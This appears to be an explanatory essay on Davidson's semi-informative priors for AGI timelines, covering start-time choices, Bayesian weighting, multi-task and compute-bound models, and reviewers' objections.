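AI was a research field by 1956. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop started from the conjecture that a machine could be made to simulate every feature of intelligence, so the field aimed at something like AGI from the beginning. The date also fits the first-trial probability of 1/300, which Davidson based on sustained research. He notes the possible objection that AI in 1956 was a tiny new branch of computer science that could have turned out to be a fad.

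A forecaster who takes that objection seriously, or who thinks that a handful of researchers had no chance of success in their first ten years, can start in 1966, as Davidson suggests. The later start raises the central forecast for 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.3%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the forecast rises from 8.9% to 9.5%.

The case for 2000 depends on hardware. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Davidson's, estimated that matching the brain's performance would take about 10^15 operations per second, and 2000 was roughly the first year when $1 billion could buy that much computing power. If AGI needs hardware on this scale, earlier researchers were bound to fail. The date is imprecise, however. The price of computation fell about tenfold every six years between 1956 and 2020, so the date moves to about 2006 if the brain does ten times as much computation as Carlsmith thought, or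 to about 2012 if a realistic budget was $10 million instead of $1 billion. A forecaster who chooses 2000 also has to believe that programmers could not have got by with much less computation than the brain uses, and nobody knows whether that is true.

### Alchemy and other old ambitions

For turning lead into gold, Davidson uses an earlier start time and a higher chance that the project is impossible. This is part of his answer to the worry that his method would give any wild project a fair chance of success each year. He adds that hardly anyone works on alchemy now.

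Some invented numbers show how much these inputs matter. Suppose a forecaster initially gives alchemy a 50% chance of being impossible and, if it is possible, a 1/300 chance of success in the first year. After 1,500 years of failure, the probability that it is impossible rises to 86%, and the chance of success in the next 16 years is 0.13%. With the same starting numbers for AGI, 64 years of failure raise the probability that it is impossible to only 55%.

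Reviewers suggested to Davidson that AGI might belong with ancient ambitions such as immortality, soothsaying, cheap gold and flying to the moon. That group is weak support for early start times, because some of these ambitions became possible quite suddenly. People landed on the moon 12 years after the first satellite. Physicists have turned other elements into gold with particle accelerators, though in tiny amounts and at great expense. The alchemists' failures were good evidence that furnaces and acids don't make gold, but they had little bearing on whether an accelerator could. The age of an ambition is therefore a bad guide to the start time, unless people have been trying all along with methods that might eventually work.

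### Late starts and high first-trial probabilities

A later start, like an earlier one, matters most when the first-trial probability is high. With calendar-year trials, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the forecast for 2036 from 9% to 12% when N is 100, but hardly changes it when N is 1,000. A forecaster who used the central value of N, 300, and ignored every failure up to the end of 2020 would still get no more than 5.1%.

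The effect is larger when trials are counted in research effort. In Davidson's high estimate, the number of AI researchers grows by 16% a year, so each calendar year has as many trials as about three and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years from 1956 count as 226 failures, and the 20 years from 2000 as 71. If N is 100, the later start raises the forecast from 15% to 25%. In the central case, where N is 300 and the field grows by 11% a year, the later start raises the forecast from 8% to 10%.

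A late start therefore helps most when the failures were most surprising. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take a century of work has to explain why 64 years of fast-growing effort did not produce it. Starting the count in 2000 removes most of the need for that explanation.

### Choosing the date to suit the conclusion

This makes it tempting to adjust the start time. An optimist who finds that a first-trial probability of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036 can argue that serious work began only in 2000 and get 19%. Restarting the count at the end of 2020, on the grounds that large language models opened a new era, gives 25%. Some recent advance can always justify a new start, and a forecaster who restarts the count after each disappointment never learns from any of them. Pessimists can instead move the start back to antiquity, which reduces any forecast to almost zero.

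A rule against ever changing the start date would be too strict, because new eras do sometimes begin. Such a rule would have misled someone in 1960 who was forecasting a moon landing. A better safeguard is to ask whether the proposed event removed an obstacle that had made success nearly impossible. The digital computer clearly did, and affordable brain-scale hardware may have. A surge of interest or investment doesn't meet this test, because it adds trials without implying that earlier ones were almost sure to fail. A forecaster who counts trials by research effort has already included the added ones.

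Keeping the first-trial probability fixed while choosing the date also helps, because a forecaster can manipulate the result most by raising both inputs together.

### Averaging over start times

When no single date stands out, Davidson's later advice is to choose several plausible ones and average the results. A simple average is not quite right, however, because some start times made the long absence of AGI much more surprising than others did. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the initial weight on each start time by the probability it gave to the failures so far, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. With one virtual success, the probability of n failures in a row is

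(N − 1)/(N + n − 1).

Suppose a forecaster uses a first-year probability of 1/300 for both start dates and initially gives equal weight to starting in 1956 and to starting in 5000 BC with every year counted equally. The probability of no AGI by the end of 2020 was 299/363, or 0.82, with the 1956 start and 299/7,319, or 0.04, with the 5000 BC start. Because AGI had not arrived by then, the weights shift to about 95:5 in favor of 1956. Equal weights would give a 2.2% probability of AGI by the end of 2036, but the updated weights give 4.0%, close to the 4.2% from the 1956 start alone.

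The next table does the same for six dates, each with an initial weight of one sixth and a first-trial probability of 1/300.

| Start time | Probability of no AGI by the end of 2020 | Updated weight | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.04 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1650 | 0.45 | 11% | 2.3% |
| 1945 | 0.80 | 21% | 4.1% |
| 1956 | 0.82 | 21% | 4.2% |
| 1966 | 0.85 | 22% | 4.3% |
| 2000 | 0.94 | 24% | 4.8% |

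The weighted average is 4.1%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the same calculation gives 2.6% for the remaining ten years.

Davidson first thought that updating the weights was optional, but later became convinced that not updating them leads to contradictions. In one of his examples, Alex gives a 50% chance that a button makes a sound half the time and a 50% chance that it never does. If Alex never updates, each press has a 25% chance of making a sound, and three presses have a 58% chance of making at least one. But Alex is 50% sure that the button will never make a sound, so the chance can't be above 50%. The correct figure is 44%, which Alex reaches by becoming more doubtful about the button after each silent press.

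Updating doesn't always eliminate the ancient start. If a forecaster pairs 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/100,000, the chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 is 0.93, higher than the modern start's 0.82. Initially equal weights then shift slightly towards the ancient start, which ends up with 53%, and the averaged forecast for 2036 falls to 2.0%. The absence of AGI doesn't count against the ancient start here because this pairing made AGI unlikely by then. To reject the pairing, a forecaster has to use the record of other ambitious research fields, since it implies only about a one in a thousand chance of success in the first century of AI research.

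The start in 2000 gains weight for a similar reason. It assumes that AGI had no chance before 2000, so every earlier failure was certain and does not count against it. This gain is justified only if the initial weight is what a sensible person would have given in 1956 to the idea that AGI must wait for brain-scale computing. Davidson insists that initial weights must not take the later failures into account. Someone who thinks of 2000 only after seeing that nothing happened before it, and then gives it a generous weight, has used the same failures twice.

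The start date made very little difference to Davidson's overall estimate, which averages several ways of counting trials. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 for both calendar years and research effort raised the estimate from 7.3% to 7.4%.

### A chance that rises gradually

With all of these start times, the chance of success jumps unrealistically from zero the day before the start to its highest value the day after, then falls slowly as failures accumulate. A 1956 start, for example, implausibly makes AGI more likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970. Starting in 1966 only moves the jump, as Davidson admits.

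His alternative is a conjunctive model, in which AGI requires several separate achievements. They could be abilities, such as driving, teaching and planning, or breakthroughs in research. Researchers work on all of them at once, and each has its own unknown chance of success, independent of the others. If each has a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance that researchers have completed all k of them after n years is

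(n/(N + n − 1))^k.

If two tasks each have a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of finishing both in the first year is 1/10,000. Within a century, it is (100/199)², or 25%, the same as for a single task at 1/300. The table compares yearly chances for models that all give AGI a 25% chance in the first century. In the ten-task model, each task has a first-trial probability of about 1/16.

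| Year of research | One task | Two tasks | Ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.01% | Almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.15% | 0.005% |
| 25 | 0.31% | 0.27% | 0.14% |
| 65 | 0.27% | 0.35% | 0.42% |
| 200 | 0.20% | 0.27% | 0.33% |

With several tasks, the yearly chance starts near zero and rises for decades, because researchers have had time to complete more of the tasks. It then slowly falls, because a very long wait suggests that at least one task is extremely hard. Davidson found that the yearly chance overtakes the simple model's after 25 to 50 years, even with a thousand tasks, and that the two differ by less than a factor of two after about 35 years.

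Replacing the jump with a gradual rise therefore makes AGI slightly more likely in the coming years. With a 1956 start, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% for one task, 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the chance that it arrives in the next ten years is 2.6% for one task, 3.4% for two and 4.2% for ten. All the models have the same chance of success over the first century, so a lower chance in the early years means a higher chance later.

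This agreement is less helpful to someone who prefers a late start. If the count begins in 2000, only 20 years had passed by the end of 2020, and the yearly chance is still rising. The ten-task model then gives a 2.8% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 6.6% for a 1956 start. A later start always raises the forecast in the simple model, but it can lower the forecast when the yearly chance rises gradually, because researchers have had less time to do the preparatory work.

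### Steps that must come in order

Davidson also tried a sequential model, in which researchers must complete the steps in order and can complete at most one per trial. Suppose there are two steps, each with a known 10% chance of completion per year once researchers reach it. AGI is impossible in the first year and has a 1% chance in the second. An outsider who learns each year only that AGI has not arrived becomes more confident that researchers have completed the first step, so the chance of AGI rises. For the outsider, the chance in year n is 10% × (n − 1)/(n + 8), which is 5% in the tenth year and 8.4% in the fiftieth.

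In Davidson's version, nobody knows how hard each step is, so the yearly chance eventually falls again. He simulated the model because it has no convenient formula. With ten steps, its yearly chance overtakes the simple model's after about 50 years, and from then on the two again agree within a factor of about two.

The agreement depends on the outsider not knowing whether researchers have taken the first step. After 50 years without success, the outsider in the two-step example gives AGI a 59% chance within the next ten years. Learning that researchers haven't yet taken the first step would lower that chance to 26%, and learning that they have would raise it to 65%. Davidson's models don't include this kind of information, and their assumptions leave open the possibility that only one step is left.

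Davidson calculated how much such information could matter if the tasks are independent. He gave each unfinished task a very generous first-trial probability of 1/2 and assumed that researchers had already worked on it for 64 years. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one task remains, 4% if two remain, and 0.8% if three remain. The forecast would also be 0.8% if researchers had started with a thousand tasks and finished 997 of them, because in the model, success at one task is no evidence about the others. Davidson calls this assumption of independence aggressive. In practice, researchers who had solved 997 problems would have good reason to expect progress on the last three.

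The models also agree only because Davidson fixes the chance of success in the first century. Suppose a forecaster instead uses a first-trial probability of 1/1000 in the simple model, which gives AGI a 33% chance within 500 years, and sets the hundred-task model to give the same 33%. Switching from the simple model to the hundred-task model then lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 0.1%. This forecaster thinks AGI involves so many separate problems that a century of work had less than a 1% chance of solving them all. Davidson thought it unreasonable to be confident in this view but reasonable to give it some weight.

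### A lower and an upper bound

Some forecasters think they know roughly where the search must end as well as where it begins. Davidson's usual rule handles this badly because it always leaves a long tail of very late dates. If AGI is assumed to be impossible with fewer than 10^20 operations of computation and 90% likely by 10^40, the rule has to put more than half of the probability below 10^23 to leave only 10% beyond 10^40.

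A log-uniform distribution avoids this by giving every tenfold increase between the two bounds the same probability. Davidson set the lower bound at 10^21 operations, about what the brain performs in two weeks, because he assumed developers would have to run an AGI for at least that long to find its faults. He set the upper bound at 10^41, Ajeya Cotra's estimate of all the computation animals' nervous systems performed over evolution. He reserved 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more than that. The other 80% is spread over 20 tenfold increases, so each gets 4%.

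By 2020, GPT-3 had used up about two and a half of the model's orders of magnitude of training compute. The model gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by then cost $100 million, and 29% if it cost $100 billion. Davidson's usual rule, with the same lower bound and a 50% chance of AGI by 10^41 FLOP, gave 13% and 22% for the same two spending levels.

Under the usual rule, the chance that the next tenfold increase in computation produces AGI has fallen from 4.8% at the lower bound to 3.7% after Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations. In the log-uniform model, it has risen from 4.0% to 5.2%, because each tenfold increase without AGI rules out part of the limited range of computation where AGI could be. If computation grows fivefold a year for ten years from Grok 4's level, the chance of AGI in that time is 36% in the log-uniform model and 21% under the usual rule.

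These numbers are only as reliable as the upper bound. Lowering it from 10^41 to 10^31 raises the chance for the next tenfold increase from 5.2% to about 15%. Repeating evolution's computation might not produce AGI, since evolution also depended on a rich environment. Developers might also succeed with far less computation. The lower bound works like any late start time and raises the same question of hindsight.

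### The reviewers' objections

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed Davidson's report, thought it paid too little attention to how the chance of success changes over time. In his view, if AGI needs three breakthroughs, a forecaster should recalculate everything after each one. The chance could also change if a government hostile to AI came to power, or if a country attacked a rival that seemed close to success. Halpern suspected that ten clever people would think of many relevant factors that Davidson had missed. Davidson accepted this last point and replied that the results were one perspective, not a comprehensive analysis.

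Halpern's deeper objection was to expressing the uncertainty as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin about which nothing is known both get a 1/2 chance of heads, although the situations differ. Averaging over start times hides a difference in the same way. The 4.1% from six dates combines forecasts between 0.2% and 4.8%, and a reader who sees only the average doesn't learn how much the forecast depends on the start date.

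Whether this matters depends on how people make decisions. In reply, Davidson imagined five equally credible models, only one of which predicts AGI soon. Investing in safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. Investing is therefore worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. Halpern prefers a rule that limits regret. Someone who doesn't invest could end up 2 worse off than if they had invested, while someone who invests can lose at most 1 by doing so, so this rule favours investing. Davidson said he had started with the simplest approach, and that comparing decision rules would have taken a much more ambitious report.

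Davidson credits the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who also reviewed his report, with connecting the number of virtual successes to the choice of comparisons. If AGI clearly belonged to one group of similarly difficult projects, a forecaster could be confident about its difficulty and use more virtual successes. But it might belong to several quite different groups, so the forecaster should use fewer, and each failure should count for more. Davidson discusses the objection to constant trials at greater length in his reply to them.

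Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with the complaint that readers have to dig for the assumptions in some mathematical papers, while good ones make them clear in the abstract and introduction. The published version of Davidson's report still has this fault in its treatment of start times. Its summary gives 15% of the weight in the central estimate to a start in 2000. According to the tables near the end, that 15% belongs to a count of computation that starts at 10^21 operations, which has nothing to do with the year 2000.

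### Edison's filaments

In a discussion of Epoch AI's guide to the report on the forum LessWrong, one reader called the constant-probability model worthless. The reader argued that, in hindsight, the earliest attempts at any invention had almost no chance of success, and later ones had little more until people met the requirements and success became nearly inevitable.

Another reader answered with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of materials for a light bulb filament. Each test was much like the last, and he might have found a suitable material early or never. The critic replied that these tests came late in a long process of invention. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb in centuries of trying, and others had been making crude ones for decades before Edison began. A constant chance of success suits a search through similar candidates,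 but it doesn't fit the long period when people developed electricity, vacuum pumps and the idea of a glowing filament.

Anson Ho, who wrote the guide, was more sympathetic to the complaint about a constant chance than to the one about trials in general. Ho pointed out that Davidson relaxes the constant-chance assumption in his extended models and argues that doing so has little effect on the results.

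Davidson could give a stronger reply, because his forecasts don't require the trials to be real. His rule assigns a probability to each year in which AGI might first arrive, and the forecast depends only on those probabilities. Suppose the critic is right that AGI becomes inevitable in some year and has no chance of arriving before then. A forecaster who has no idea which year that is could spread the probability over the possible years exactly as Davidson does. After 64 years without AGI, the chance of its arriving by 2036 would be the same 4.2%. The critic's forecast should differ only if there is evidence about which year it is, such as a list of requirements and a judgment of which ones researchers have already met.
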